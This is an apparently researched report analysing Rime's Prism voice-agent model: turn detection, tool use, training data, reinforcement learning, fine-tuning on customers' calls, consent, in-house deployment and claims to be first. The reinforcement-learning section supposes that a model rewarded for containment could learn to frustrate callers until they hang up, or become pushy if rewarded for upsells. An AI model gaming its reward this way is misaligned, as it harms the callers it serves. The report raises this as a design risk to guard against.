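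Mistakes in turn detection are more serious when tools are involved. A caller might say "Cancel my order", pause, and add "the second one, I mean." If the agent takes the pause as the end of the turn, it may cancel the wrong order before the caller has finished. Deepgram's agent had this problem because it starts preparing a reply before its speech recognizer confirms that the turn is over. The agent held back the audio until then but sent tool calls immediately. Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed* adds an option to delay the tool call and discard it if the caller keeps speaking. The Prism entries in Rime's changelog list no equivalent, and with the minimum silence at zero, a brief pause could trigger the error. A company using Prism should have its backend block any cancellation until the agent has read the order back and the caller has said yes.

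Developers can change Prism's tools as well as its instructions during a call, which helps with security. The electricity company could start every call with a single tool that checks the caller's identity, and add the balance lookup and payment tools only after the caller passes. Until then, a fraudster can't persuade the model to use those tools, because it doesn't have them. The billing system should still make its own checks. Once the caller passes, the company could also add their account history to the conversation. In November Rime raised the limit on the messages that developers can add to a conversation from 4,000 characters to 65,536, or roughly 11,000 English words.

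### Connecting a program to Prism

All of this passes through the WebSocket connection as events, which are small labelled messages. The developer's program sends one event to set the instructions and turn detection, then a stream of events containing the caller's audio. Prism sends events when the caller stops speaking, when a reply begins and when it ends, along with the audio and text of the reply.

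Rime borrowed event names from the beta version of OpenAI's Realtime interface, so older OpenAI clients should need the fewest changes. OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) dates the interface's launch to October 2024 and its general release to August 2025, and OpenAI renamed some events for the general release. For example, the event that carries the model's audio, "response.audio.delta", became "response.output_audio.delta". According to Fish Audio, which uses the newer names in its own service, OpenAI's current software packages use them too. A company that built its agent in 2026 would therefore have to translate names before trying Prism. The translation is tedious but easy, and will probably take less time than retesting the agent's instructions, tools and turn settings with Prism.

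Moving back could be harder, because the adjustable minimum silence, the phrase lists and reply review are Rime's own additions, and a company that relies on them would have to rebuild them elsewhere. Developers can avoid handling events themselves by using a framework that supports Prism, such as LiveKit or Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for voice agents. But Rime documents the phrase lists and the command to end a turn only for the WebSocket interface, so using a framework may give developers less control.

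The direct route also leaves more work to the developer. For instance, Prism closes a connection if it receives nothing for 75 seconds, so a program that stops sending audio while a caller is on hold has to keep answering Prism's connection checks to avoid losing the call.

### GPT-Live and the case for full duplex

With GPT-Live, OpenAI removed the turn detector from the path between the caller's audio and the voice model instead of improving it. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, says the model decides many times a second whether to talk, listen, wait, interrupt, make a listening noise or use a tool.

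A model that has to react this quickly can't think for long, so GPT-Live leaves harder questions to a reasoning model, initially GPT-5.5. To shorten the wait, OpenAI loads the conversation's initial context into the reasoning model at the start of the call and keeps the model ready until the call ends. Tools also run separately from the audio. Uberti and Malkani explain that a slow tool can delay its own result but not the conversation. Prism's fillers deal with the same problem on a smaller scale.

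A full-duplex model still has to judge whether the electricity customer has more digits to read, but a wrong guess matters less because a model such as GPT-Live can say "mm-hmm" after four digits and keep listening. The DeepLearning.AI article therefore goes too far when it argues that full duplex makes guessing whether the user has finished "redundant".

OpenAI also still has to divide speech into turns, because its chat display, analytics and some safety systems need separate messages. A server works out afterwards who was speaking when. It treats the latest message as provisional and finalizes it once one person has been speaking for long enough. Finalizing too early fragments the transcript, while waiting delays it. Turn detection involves much the same tradeoff, but here the caller doesn't hear the consequences.

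In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to its predecessor about three times out of four. The predecessor was a single model that handled reasoning itself, so the preference may partly reflect better answers from GPT-5.5.

Full duplex also has drawbacks for a business. LiveKit notes that GPT-Live can't speak a script word for word, and that developers can't configure its turn detection or give it a separate text-to-speech voice. If the caller interrupts, LiveKit's software can silence the audio, but the model keeps speaking until it stops by itself. OpenAI's safety checks can cut off a reply partway through, when the caller may already have heard some of it. Prism's arrangement would be easier to use for a bank that must read out a fixed disclosure.

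### Is Prism full duplex?

LiveKit lists Prism as turn-based, meaning that it waits for the caller to finish before responding. The label isn't conclusive, since LiveKit also gives it to GPT-Live 1.1, which it lists under OpenAI's older Realtime interface. But the label fits Prism's settings, which include a minimum silence before the caller's turn can end. That setting makes sense only in a system that divides the call into turns.

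Prism processes the caller's speech while it talks, which it must do to count the words in an interruption or recognize "uh-huh". In that limited sense it listens and speaks at once, as most interruptible agents do. The feature announced on 11 November is for acknowledgments by the caller. Rime's changelog doesn't describe Prism making such sounds itself while the caller is speaking.

Coda was trained on full-duplex conversations, which may help a speech generator sound natural but doesn't enable the whole agent to say "mm-hmm" at a suitable moment while a caller is still talking. A buyer can test for this ability by telling Prism a long, rambling story about a faulty meter. If Prism is turn-based, it should stay silent until it predicts that the caller has finished.

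## Training data and fine-tuning on a company's own calls

A speech model learns when to answer, wait or let the other person speak from recordings of people doing those things. Rime's founders were recording conversations before they had a product, and Rime now presents those recordings as one of Prism's main advantages. The company also promises further training on customers' own calls, which contain product names, accents and complaints that studio recordings lack.

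### Why each speaker needs a separate track

Suppose Rime records two friends planning a trip. Ana says, "We could get the early train and then walk from the station." Ben says "uh-huh" after "train", then breaks in with "Wait, how early?" as Ana reaches "walk". On a single shared track, their voices merge wherever they overlap. Software can try to separate them afterwards, but it tends to make the most mistakes during overlaps, which are what a model learns about interruptions from. If Ana and Ben each have their own microphone and track, it is clear who made every sound, including a sigh or an "um".

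Training software can then use the timing to work out much of what happened. Ben's "uh-huh" was short and Ana kept talking, so it was probably a backchannel. Ana stopped soon after "Wait", so that was an interruption. If Ana pauses for a second and carries on while Ben stays silent, the pause didn't end her turn, although a simple timer might have treated it as the end. Developers can collect thousands of such examples without paying anyone to label them. They can also use each recording twice by training the model to respond as Ben and then as Ana.

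Rime describes its recordings as "channel-separated", with the interruptions and hesitations left in. Prism probably can't use everything in them, because it appears to be turn-based. It can learn from a listener's "uh-huh" to keep talking when a caller makes that sound, but it can't yet learn to say "uh-huh" while a caller is talking.

### Recording friends and family

Clifford said on the Convo AI World Podcast that the founders set up their first studio in about 2020, while they still had day jobs. They built vocal booths for around $5,000, with advice from consultants whose usual clients spent far more, and recorded ten hours a day. They recorded people talking to a friend or relative rather than actors reading a script. The founders didn't know what the recordings would be worth and considered selling them to AI labs.

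In an interview for Cerebral Valley's *Rime*, Clifford described the collection as full-duplex conversation, recorded before many people were training speech-to-speech models. Axios reported that by 2025 the collection included regional accents from Boston to Texas. Clifford said on the podcast that Rime was still recording every day and hiring studios around the world.

Recorded conversation takes more work to prepare than scripted speech because it has to be transcribed. The founders typed the early transcripts themselves, then trained a speech recognizer to help. They kept each "um", abandoned word and false start because these carry meaning. For example, an "err" followed by silence often means the speaker is about to continue, which helps a turn detector.

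Another weakness of the recordings is that friends chatting in a quiet booth don't sound much like a customer disputing a bill from a moving car. Clifford's audiobook-trained model failed on conversation, and a model trained only on friendly conversation could similarly fail on angry phone calls. Developers can add noise to clean audio and reduce it to telephone quality, but adding real anger is harder. Rime seems to have recognized part of this problem. Clifford told Cerebral Valley that 80% of a typical business call consists of confirming information, such as the spelling of a name, and that Rime was collecting more data to support such calls.

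### Did the studios record millions of hours?

In the launch release, Rime says Prism's base model learned from "millions of hours" of conversation captured in its own studios, but further down it says the studios captured "thousands of hours".

The larger figure would require a very large recording operation. "Millions" implies at least two million hours. One hundred rooms, each recording eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would produce 200,000 hours a year and take ten years to reach that total.

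| Recording pace | Hours per year | Time to record two million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pace: 10 hours a day, every day | 3,650 | 548 years |
| 100 rooms, 8 hours a day, 250 days a year | 200,000 | 10 years |
| 1,000 rooms on the same schedule | 2,000,000 | 1 year |

At the founders' pace, Rime would have recorded about 22,000 hours in six years, which fits "thousands". The cost also makes millions of hours less likely. If Rime had paid each speaker only $10 an hour, two million hours of two-person conversation would have cost $40 million, more than the $29.5 million it raised in its two announced funding rounds.

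The tenfold expansion that Rime planned with its Series A money is unlikely to have closed the gap. If Rime already had 200,000 hours, finishing the expansion in the fifteen weeks before the launch would have required more than 2,100 rooms recording eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Rime doesn't explain the difference in the release, but the millions could include conversations that Rime licensed from others, with the studios supplying only a small part. They could also include audio used to train an earlier model on which Rime built Prism. SiliconANGLE reports that PolyAI built on existing models in this way, taking open-weight models, which anyone can download, and training them further on its own data. Clifford has described building speech generators similarly, from language models already trained on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text.

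Rime could instead be counting repeated passes over the same audio. Training a model 100 times on 20,000 hours of recordings would add up to two million hours, though developers usually report only distinct hours. The company might also have confused minutes with hours, since two million minutes is about 33,000 hours. Or the actual figure could be several hundred thousand hours, which "thousands" understates and "millions" exaggerates.

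The source of Prism's training data matters to a buyer because licensed recordings or someone else's model may come with different permissions from Rime's own recordings. The number and variety of speakers may matter more than the hours of audio, since more recordings of the same people don't add the speakers who are missing. On the podcast, Clifford said that systems trained on volunteers reading audiobooks did worse on speakers of African-American English, who were missing from the data.

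### Reinforcement learning

Base training mainly teaches a model to imitate, for example by predicting what a speaker will say next. People in recordings also mishear, ramble and ignore each other, so the model learns to do the same. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which developers score the model's own responses and train it to produce more of the ones that score well.

The developers play the model the audio of the clinic's patient who paused and sighed before accepting a Thursday appointment, and have it respond several times. A person, a set of rules or another model scores each response. The training software then compares each score with the average and adjusts the weights to make above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. The scores below are invented, and their average is 0.4.

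| Response | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| "Would another day be easier?" | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| "I have ten o'clock on Thursday. Would that work?" | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| "Great, you're booked for Thursday!" | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Three seconds of silence, then "Hello?" | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Repeating this over thousands of conversations should teach the model to ask again after a sigh. This is one common form of the method, but Rime calls its own version "proprietary" and doesn't describe the scoring. It says it used thousands of hours of human conversation at this stage so that Prism would detect frustration and hesitation, avoid long silences, and improve containment, the share of calls the agent completes without passing them to a person.

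Dead air is the easiest of these to score, because software can time it. But a model rewarded only for answering quickly will learn to interrupt, so the developers have to penalize interruptions too. That balance seems to have needed more work after launch, since in late November Rime made Prism wait longer before answering callers it kept interrupting.

Containment, the share of calls that never reach a person, is easy to measure, but rewarding the model for it is risky. A caller who gives up in frustration also never reaches a person, so unless the developers treat that call as a failure, the model could learn to frustrate callers until they hang up. Rime also says Prism uses emotion to route calls. If that means sending angry callers to staff, it would lower containment in the calls where a person is most useful.

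Other business results have similar problems. On the podcast, Clifford counted a fast-food call as a success if the caller completed the order and bought something extra, and as a bigger success if they also said thank you. Software could detect all three. But an agent trained only on extra sales might become pushy, and tracking callers' thanks would only partly guard against that.

Frustration and hesitation are the hardest to score, because someone has to decide what the caller felt and what a good response would have been. Clifford acknowledged this when Rime announced its Series A in July, saying, "There's no unit test for sounding like you care." (A unit test is a small automatic check that programmers run on their code.) Rime responded by using its linguists' judgment as a research instrument. That is a sensible way to design a scorer, but it doesn't show outsiders how well the scorer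 works.

### Evidence that Prism understands emotion

Rime advertises "Human-Grade Emotional Understanding," but its launch release gives no score for recognizing emotion. The business trial cited in the release measured order details and dead air, and a model can improve on both without detecting that a caller is upset.

The Prism entries in the November changelog mention no emotion label, confidence score or setting that would let developers see when Prism identifies a caller as frustrated. A developer could give Prism a tool for transferring calls, instruct it to use the tool when a caller sounds upset, and then check the transferred calls. This would reveal false alarms but not the upset callers Prism failed to transfer.

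False alarms could be common even with a fairly good detector. Suppose, using invented rates, that 50 of every 1,000 callers are frustrated, and Prism detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 40 frustrated callers and 95 calm ones, so about 70% of the transfers would be unnecessary. A company with few staff might prefer a stricter detector, even if it misses more frustrated callers.

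To support the "human-grade" claim, Rime could have several people label a set of real calls, then compare Prism's agreement with them to their agreement with one another. Rime could also test a text-only model on the transcripts, because words such as "this is the third time I've called" reveal frustration without any sound. Prism would have to outperform that model on calls where the words are neutral. The results should also be broken down by accent. Clifford's observation about African-American English concerned other speech systems, but a model trained on few speakers of a dialect could also mistake their ordinary tone for anger.

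### What fine-tuning can change

A developer can train several parts of a speech model. The division below assumes that Prism is a half-cascade, which its documented features suggest but don't prove.

| Part | Its job | What fine-tuning could improve | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | Turns the caller's sound into numbers | Recognizing accents, product names and speech on noisy lines | Callers' audio with accurate transcripts |
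| Language model | Chooses the words and tool calls | Responding to reluctance, following company procedures | Conversations paired with good replies and tool calls |
| Speech generator | Turns the reply into sound | The voice, accent or language | Clean recordings of the desired voice, with transcripts |

Training one part may not improve the others. In *Personalize your product's text-to-speech voice for any language*, Dhumal (2026) reports that fine-tuning a text-to-speech model for Turkish reduced speech errors by more than 90%. A voice agent using that model would speak better Turkish but wouldn't understand Turkish callers any better. Rime doesn't say in the release which parts of Prism it trains for customers. Training only the speech generator wouldn't help the clinic, because its agent's problem is that it misses the reluctance in a patient's voice.

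Companies could already fine-tune parts of a cascade. On the podcast, Clifford described voice applications with 15, 20 or 30 fine-tuned language models, each handling one part of the call. Those models usually learn from transcripts, but the training examples for a speech-to-speech model can include the audio.

### Full and low-rank updates

Most of a model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 numbers, and a model has many such matrices.

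A low-rank update leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

W′ is the matrix that the tuned model uses. If the developer chooses a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a matrix the same size as W, but training has to set only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W contains. Developers usually start with B full of zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

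The small matrices need less memory to train, and a supplier can keep one base model with a separate pair of B and A matrices for each customer. If a new version goes wrong, the supplier can restore the old one. However, BA can represent only a limited range of changes. That range may be enough to teach the model a clinic's booking style, but a new language might need a higher rank or full fine-tuning.

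Rime doesn't say in the release which fine-tuning method it uses, and the choice affects Clifford's promise that Prism "becomes yours". A low-rank update fits one version of Rime's base model and is useless without it. Rime moved Prism to a new model about four weeks after the launch, and a customer with a low-rank update for the old one would probably have had to retrain and retest it or stay on the old version. A customer with a fully fine-tuned copy could keep using it, but would also have to repeat the training to benefit from the new base model.

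### Which calls to train on

Large companies have plenty of call recordings. Clifford told Cerebral Valley that Rime's median customer handled between 30,000 and 100,000 calls a day. If calls average three minutes, even the lower figure comes to 1,500 hours a day. Two days of calls would roughly match the low end of the "thousands of hours" of audio that Rime used for reinforcement learning.

Useful examples are much rarer. If one patient in 200 accepts an appointment reluctantly, 30,000 calls contain 150 such cases, and someone has to find them. For each one, the training set needs the patient's audio up to that point and a good response. If the clinic's receptionist said "Great, see you Thursday", the clinic would have to write a better reply or leave the call out, because training on the original would teach Prism to repeat the mistake.

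The records should also include each tool call, its result and how the phone call ended. A transcript in which the agent says "You're booked" looks like a success even if the calendar rejected the booking. Recordings with the patient and receptionist on separate tracks are best, for the same reason as in Rime's studio. If the phone system saved both voices on one track, the clinic would have to separate them and discard the calls where that failed.

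Calls handled by people and calls handled by Prism have different problems as training data. Receptionists know how to calm an upset patient, but they also take shortcuts and say things such as "I'll ask the nurse", which software can't do unless someone builds that feature. Prism's own calls fit the tools it has, but training on them without corrections would reinforce its errors.

### Prompts and pronunciation dictionaries

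A company can fix many faults without fine-tuning. If the clinic changes its opening hours, it should update the prompt or the database behind a tool. Training the new hours into the weights would take longer, and the model might still sometimes give the old ones.

A pronunciation dictionary suits a different problem, such as when an agent keeps mispronouncing "cystic fibrosis". It specifies which sounds a speech generator should use for a word and leaves the weights unchanged. Clifford argued on the podcast that customers should be able to fix a word without waiting for Rime to retrain a model. Rime has a tool that converts a recording of a word into phonetic spelling, so developers don't need to know a phonetic alphabet, but the changelog doesn't mention the tool for Prism.

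Rime has varied in how much it emphasizes prompting and fine-tuning. In July, Boysen said the company aimed to let developers watch a live conversation and improve it with a prompt. In October, Clifford dismissed a generic model with a custom prompt as "a rental with your logo on it". The two approaches can work together. The clinic could start with an instruction to ask again when a patient sounds unsure, and pay for fine-tuning only if Prism still failed to detect the uncertainty.

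### Overfitting and lost skills

A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training calls instead of patterns that apply to other calls. Suppose the clinic trains Prism on calls from October, when many patients wanted flu shots. In March, Prism might keep offering flu shots to people who called about something else. The usual protection is to hold some calls back from training and test the model on them. These calls should come from a later month and different patients, because offering flu shots would also score well on other October calls.

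Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the training calls don't exercise. A model trained heavily on bookings might get worse at cancellations or at following a changed instruction. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in general examples and making smaller changes, but they still need to test the old skills. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes a text model, Qwen, that answered in Thai when asked for Lao. After Together AI trained it to imitate a larger model's Lao translations, Qwen reached 93% of the larger model's score and kept its Thai intact. The Thai test matters as much as the Lao gain, because a model that had replaced Thai with Lao could have got the same Lao score.

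These tests are harder to keep up if training never stops. Rime says Prism is "dynamically trained on your own calls" but doesn't say how often the weights change. If they changed every night, the clinic could approve an agent on Monday and have a different one on Tuesday. Callers might even influence the agent on purpose. For example, if training treated calls that ended with a waived fee as successes, callers could repeatedly claim that the clinic had waived one. A safer routine would be to collect calls for a few weeks, train a new version, test it and keep the old one as a backup.

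### Callers' consent

A company may own its recordings without having its callers' permission to train on them. Some US states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree to the recording. The usual notice that a call "may be recorded for quality purposes" doesn't make clear that the company might use the recording to train a commercial AI model.

Rime says in its documentation that it doesn't train its models on customer data unless the customer explicitly opts in. The customer here is the clinic, which would still have to handle its patients' consent. Rime last updated that page on 20 August, before Prism came out. According to the page, Rime collects only character counts by default, which suits a text-to-speech service but doesn't make clear what happens to the audio of Prism's callers.

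An earlier version of Rime's *Privacy and compliance* described a request setting that let developers authorize training on a single utterance. It was off by default, and the August page no longer mentions it. A similar setting would be useful for Prism because a clinic could then include only calls from patients who had agreed. The dashboard has a separate option to let Rime keep request data, but Rime states that this option "does not permit model training".

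AssemblyAI's *data retention and model training* says the company trains on certain customer files where the contract allows it, after a process meant to remove personal information. It excludes customers who opt out, use its European servers or have signed a Business Associate Addendum, a contract for handling US patient data. A hospital that has signed one wouldn't contribute to AssemblyAI's models. Prism's appeal to hospitals, by contrast, depends on using their calls to train a model that only they use. A hospital's contract with Rime should therefore say whether Rime may also use the calls, or anything it learns from them, to improve the base model for everyone else.

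Removing names and account numbers protects privacy less in audio than in text, because a voice can itself identify a person. It can also reveal things the person didn't intend to share. Clifford, who worked on voice biometrics at Stanford, said on the podcast that a neural network can predict reasonably accurately from speech whether someone will develop Parkinson's disease. Cutting sensitive passages also removes useful examples, such as people pausing while they read out a long number.

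If a patient later withdraws consent, the clinic can delete the recording, but its effect on the weights remains. The reliable way to remove that effect is to retrain without the recording. This takes less computation with a low-rank update, because the supplier can discard the small matrices and train new ones on the remaining calls.

### What customers can do now

Rime can fine-tune Prism, at least for selected partners, since the Revmo trial described in the launch release used a fine-tuned version. On 28 October, Rime wrote in the present tense about training on customers' calls. But according to a report published two days later, it was still working with pilot companies to develop a tuning API, through which customers would submit their own training data.

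On 25 November, Rime's changelog still listed no tuning API for Prism, and no price, minimum amount of data or file format for fine-tuning. Rime may be fine-tuning Prism privately for its pilot companies, which would be a reasonable way to start because fine-tuning can go wrong in many ways.

Rime's documentation lists custom training only for voices. A business can order a clone of a particular voice, which Rime trains on Coda or Mist. That could give the clinic's agent a distinctive voice, but it wouldn't help the agent notice when a patient is reluctant. To improve that, a company without a private arrangement with Rime can still only change Prism's instructions, tools and settings.

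## Running the model in-house and the claim to be first

A hospital that hesitates to give Rime its patients' calls for fine-tuning may not want those calls to pass through Rime's servers either. In the launch release, Rime offers such customers "Total Deployment Ownership", which lets them run Prism on their own premises or in a private cloud, a closed-off part of a cloud provider's data centre that the customer controls. Rime had already documented how to run its text-to-speech models this way, which gives a good idea of what running Prism in-house would involve.

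### What the customer has to set up

Vendors usually deliver a model for in-house use as a container image, a package that holds the weights and the software to run them. The customer copies the image to a server with a graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations. According to Rime's setup guide for Coda and Mist, the server also needs eight virtual processors, 32 GiB of memory, 50 GB of storage, a recent NVIDIA driver and one of two versions of Linux. Mist runs on a modest GPU such as NVIDIA's T4, while Rime tells Coda customers to check the GPU requirements with the company before they set up a server.

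The container won't start without a licence file, which Rime signs and supplies, and a key for reporting usage. Speechmatics, which sells speech recognition, also has customers start its GPU container with a licence file, so Rime's arrangement isn't unusual.

If the clinic runs Prism in-house, a patient's call arrives through a phone company, and a gateway at the clinic turns it into an audio stream. The clinic's own program passes the audio to the Prism container, checks each part of the reply, and carries out tool calls such as booking the Thursday appointment. A customer of Rime's cloud service also needs a phone connection, review rules and tools. Running Prism in-house adds the model server and the need for someone to fix it when it fails, including on weekends.

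Rime's Coda container doesn't check which programs are sending it requests, so the customer has to put a gateway in front of it that does. The container also takes time to load, and Rime's example script waits up to ten minutes for it. A clinic with one server could miss calls for that long after a crash, unless it sent them to its receptionists.

Updates also take work. From 28 October to 25 November, Rime published six on-premises releases of Coda and Mist. One increased Coda's GPU memory use by about 400 MiB, and another changed its error messages, so customers had to recheck any software that read them. Customers can skip releases, but not indefinitely. Rime stopped publishing new images of the first version of Coda within six months of its launch, and when updates to Arcana ended in August, in-house customers stopped getting security patches for it.

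### GPUs and delay

A cloud service shares its GPUs among many customers, while a company that runs a model in-house has to pay for enough of them to handle its own busiest minutes. The table below compares a small clinic with a call centre that takes 30,000 calls a day, the low end of Clifford's range for Rime's median customer. It assumes three-minute calls spread over ten hours, a peak of twice the average, and 20 simultaneous calls per GPU. (The number of calls per GPU is invented. Rime gives no such figure for Prism in the release or the changelog.)

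| | Clinic | Call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 200 | 30,000 |
| Average simultaneous calls during opening hours | 1 | 150 |
| Simultaneous calls at the peak | 2 | 300 |
| GPUs needed at the peak | 1 | 15 |
| Share of GPU capacity used over 24 hours | 2% | 21% |

The clinic would barely use its GPU but would still want a second one as a backup. It would do better to use a cloud service unless it had a strong privacy reason not to. The call centre could justify the purchase more easily, especially if it used the GPUs at night for other work, such as transcribing the day's recordings.

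Rime has also presented in-house use as a way to reduce delay. In 2025 the company expected 90% of its volume to be on-premises by the end of that year, VentureBeat reported. The forecast shows that Rime was planning around in-house customers well before Prism.

Running Prism in-house saves little network time. Rime estimates that using Coda through its cloud adds 25 to 50 milliseconds from most of the continental United States, which few callers would notice in a reply that takes half a second. The saving is larger if a company uses reply review, because when Prism runs in Rime's cloud, each part of the reply has to go to the company's server and the decision has to come back.

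Having too few GPUs can add much more delay than the network does. Rime tested Coda with a burst of requests on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. Before the 11 November update, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 992 milliseconds for the first audio, and afterwards at least 683. A company that moved in-house to save 50 milliseconds could easily lose ten times as much at its busiest moments with too few GPUs.

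### Which data stays inside?

Rime says that when a customer runs Coda or Mist in-house, the text and audio stay within the customer's deployment. The container checks its licence locally when it starts, then sends Rime total usage counts for billing. If it can't reach Rime, it keeps producing speech and stores the usage reports, by default for up to a week, then starts deleting the oldest.

Some customers still use an older setup that splits the work between two containers, one of which connects to Rime to confirm that the licence is active and to report usage. A hospital that wants its phones to keep working during an internet outage should therefore choose the newer version, but it needs to track the licence's expiry date. The newer container checks the licence only at startup and won't start if it has expired, so the hospital might not discover the problem until a server restarts.

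If Rime packages Prism in the same way, the patient's audio and Prism's replies would stay on the clinic's server while the model processes them. But the call has already travelled over a phone company's network, and perhaps through an internet phone service. If another company hosts the clinic's calendar, that company receives the patient's name and appointment time. Data can also leave in logs that the clinic sends to an outside monitoring service, or in a recording sent to Rime to get a fault fixed.

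Fine-tuning could be the biggest exception. Rime advertises a model that learns from a company's calls and runs entirely inside the company, but Rime doesn't say in the release where the training takes place. If Rime trains the model on its own servers, the clinic has to send Rime the recordings it wanted to keep in-house. Training on the clinic's machines would avoid this, but the clinic would need more GPU capacity for training than for answering calls.

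### Could customers run Prism in-house by late November?

In its launch announcement, Rime wrote that companies "can run Prism entirely within their own infrastructure". Its documentation didn't yet explain how. The six on-premises releases up to 25 November contained only two text-to-speech models, Coda and Mist, and Rime's changelog listed Prism as available through the cloud. On 2 November, the setup guide covered the same two models. On 25 November, the front page of Rime's documentation still named Coda as the model that could run in a private cloud or on-premises, and described Prism as an API, a service that programs reach over a network.

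There is one hint that private copies existed. In November Rime added a time stamp to Prism's messages and warned developers that it would be missing from messages sent by "a Prism image that predates the field". So Prism is packaged as an image. A lasting warning makes more sense if some customers, perhaps Dialpad or one of Rime's pilot companies, run copies that Rime can't update itself. But Rime's own cloud presumably runs on images too, and the warning may only have covered the days before Rime updated all its servers.

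A company without such an arrangement would have to ask Rime's sales staff which GPUs Prism needs, how many calls each can handle, whether the licence check works offline, whether reply review behaves as it does in the cloud, and what happens when the contract ends. Clifford promised a model that "becomes yours", but a Coda customer can't restart the engine after the licence expires. If Prism's licence works the same way, the clinic could have a copy of a model trained on its own patients' calls and be unable to use it.

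A hospital that had to keep its calls in-house in November could still build a cascade. It could use Coda for the voice, but would need speech recognition and a language model from other suppliers, because Rime's published on-premises images only generate speech. For healthcare calls, NVIDIA recommends a set of containers that run on the hospital's own GPUs and include streaming speech recognition, a language model and a voice in nine languages. The calls would stay private, but the language model would receive only a transcript, which would leave out sounds such as a sigh before "I suppose".

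### SOC 2 and HIPAA

Rime says customers can run Prism on-premises or in a private cloud "while remaining fully SOC 2 and HIPAA compliant". Both terms apply to organizations and how they handle data, so installing the model doesn't make a customer compliant, even if Rime's wording sounds as though it does.

A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's assessment of a service provider's controls, such as who can log in to its servers and how it responds to a break-in. A Type II report tests whether those controls worked over a period, usually several months, while a Type I report describes them on a single date. On its compliance page, Rime dates its Type II certification to May 2025, about seventeen months before it launched Prism. Customers normally expect a new report every year, so a buyer should ask for the latest one and check that it covers Prism.

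These audits cover the systems the vendor operates. According to Deepgram's *Data Privacy Compliance*, its auditor evaluated the controls that protect data the company processes in the cloud. OpenAI similarly describes an audit of the infrastructure behind its API and business products. If the clinic runs Prism on its own server, Rime's auditor has not examined that server or who can log in to it. Rime's report would still be accurate if the clinic left the container open to every computer on its network.

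HIPAA is the US law that protects patients' health information. It applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle such information for them, but not to a pizza chain using Prism to take orders. Organizations covered by the law must, among other things, assess risks to patient data, control and record access to it, and train their staff. The US government doesn't certify compliance, so Rime's claim to be HIPAA compliant as of February 2024 is its own statement about its practices.

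A vendor that handles patient data for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement, such as AssemblyAI's addendum. Rime offers one on request. OpenAI offers one to healthcare customers of its API "to support their HIPAA compliance requirements", according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The hospital still has its own obligations even after the vendor signs.

If a clinic ran Prism in-house, and Rime only supplied the software and never had access to the calls, the clinic might not need an agreement with Rime, but it would have to provide all the safeguards itself. It would need an agreement as soon as Rime's engineers logged in to fix a fault and could see patient data, or received recordings for fine-tuning. Deleting patients' names from the recordings wouldn't remove the need for an agreement, because voiceprints are also on HIPAA's standard list of identifiers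 to remove.

Privacy law is often a weaker argument for in-house use than vendors suggest. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs hospitals would need to run a model in-house, argues that HIPAA, combined with other countries' rules on where health data may go, excludes most cloud transcription services. But HIPAA itself allows hospitals to use the cloud, as OpenAI's agreements show. Rules that keep data within a country are a better reason, although a cloud provider with servers there can satisfy many of them.

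### Speech models that companies could already fine-tune

Rime has repeatedly changed its claim to be first. In July it promised the first "enterprise-ready" speech-to-speech model. In October it announced the first "fine-tunable frontier" speech-to-speech model in a headline, and in the text below called Prism the industry's first "fine-tunable enterprise-grade" model and the only one "dynamically trained on your own calls".

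The claim would be false without the word "frontier" or "enterprise-grade". In 2024, the French research lab Kyutai released Moshi, a full-duplex model that takes in audio directly and answers in audio. Kyutai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone change them and use the result commercially, provided they give credit.

NVIDIA did just that. Roy, Raiman and colleagues, in *NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, describe how they turned Moshi, which had one fixed voice and role, into a model that can take on any role a developer describes in writing. They trained it further on three sets of conversations:

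| Training data | Conversations | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of real conversations | 7,303 | 1,217 |
| Synthetic question-and-answer sessions | 39,322 | 410 |
| Synthetic customer-service calls | 105,410 | 1,840 |

Language models wrote the dialogue for the synthetic conversations, and a text-to-speech model voiced it. These conversations taught PersonaPlex to stick to its role, but the voices lacked the variety of real speech. The real recordings supplied natural pauses, interruptions and backchannels. Roy and colleagues found that the finished model combined role adherence with these natural speech patterns, and appeared to keep Moshi's existing conversational skills.

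This is good evidence that fine-tuning a speech-to-speech model for business calls can work, and that it doesn't take millions of hours. The three sets total less than 3,500 hours, or under three days of three-minute calls at the call centre described above. This evidence makes Rime's promise to customers more believable, but it weakens the company's claim to have been first.

PersonaPlex is far from a finished phone agent. In NVIDIA's banking demonstration, the agent explains why the bank declined a $1,200 purchase in Miami by a customer who normally shops in Seattle. The developers had put these details in its instructions before the call. NVIDIA's description mentions no tool calls. Without them, a bank would have to identify the caller and load the account details in advance, and the agent couldn't unblock the card afterwards. A developer could train PersonaPlex to issue tool calls, but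 Prism already has that feature.

Deepgram had also tried to combine the fluency of speech-to-speech models with the control that businesses want. In April, Deepgram (2025) announced an architecture that connects speech recognition, a language model and speech generation through their internal states, so that tone and pacing could carry over from one part to the next. It called this a first step toward training a single controllable model. Rime was not the first to see the need, though Deepgram did not claim that customers could fine-tune its architecture.

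### In-house agents from Mistral and Salesforce

The French company Mistral launched a rival for business calls about a week before Prism. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* presents a kit for building voice agents in more than 50 languages, which customers can use through Mistral's European servers or deploy themselves. In the demonstration, the agent looks up a patient's referral letter with one tool, explains it, and books an appointment with another. Mistral describes transcription and speech synthesis as components of the kit, which suggests a cascade.

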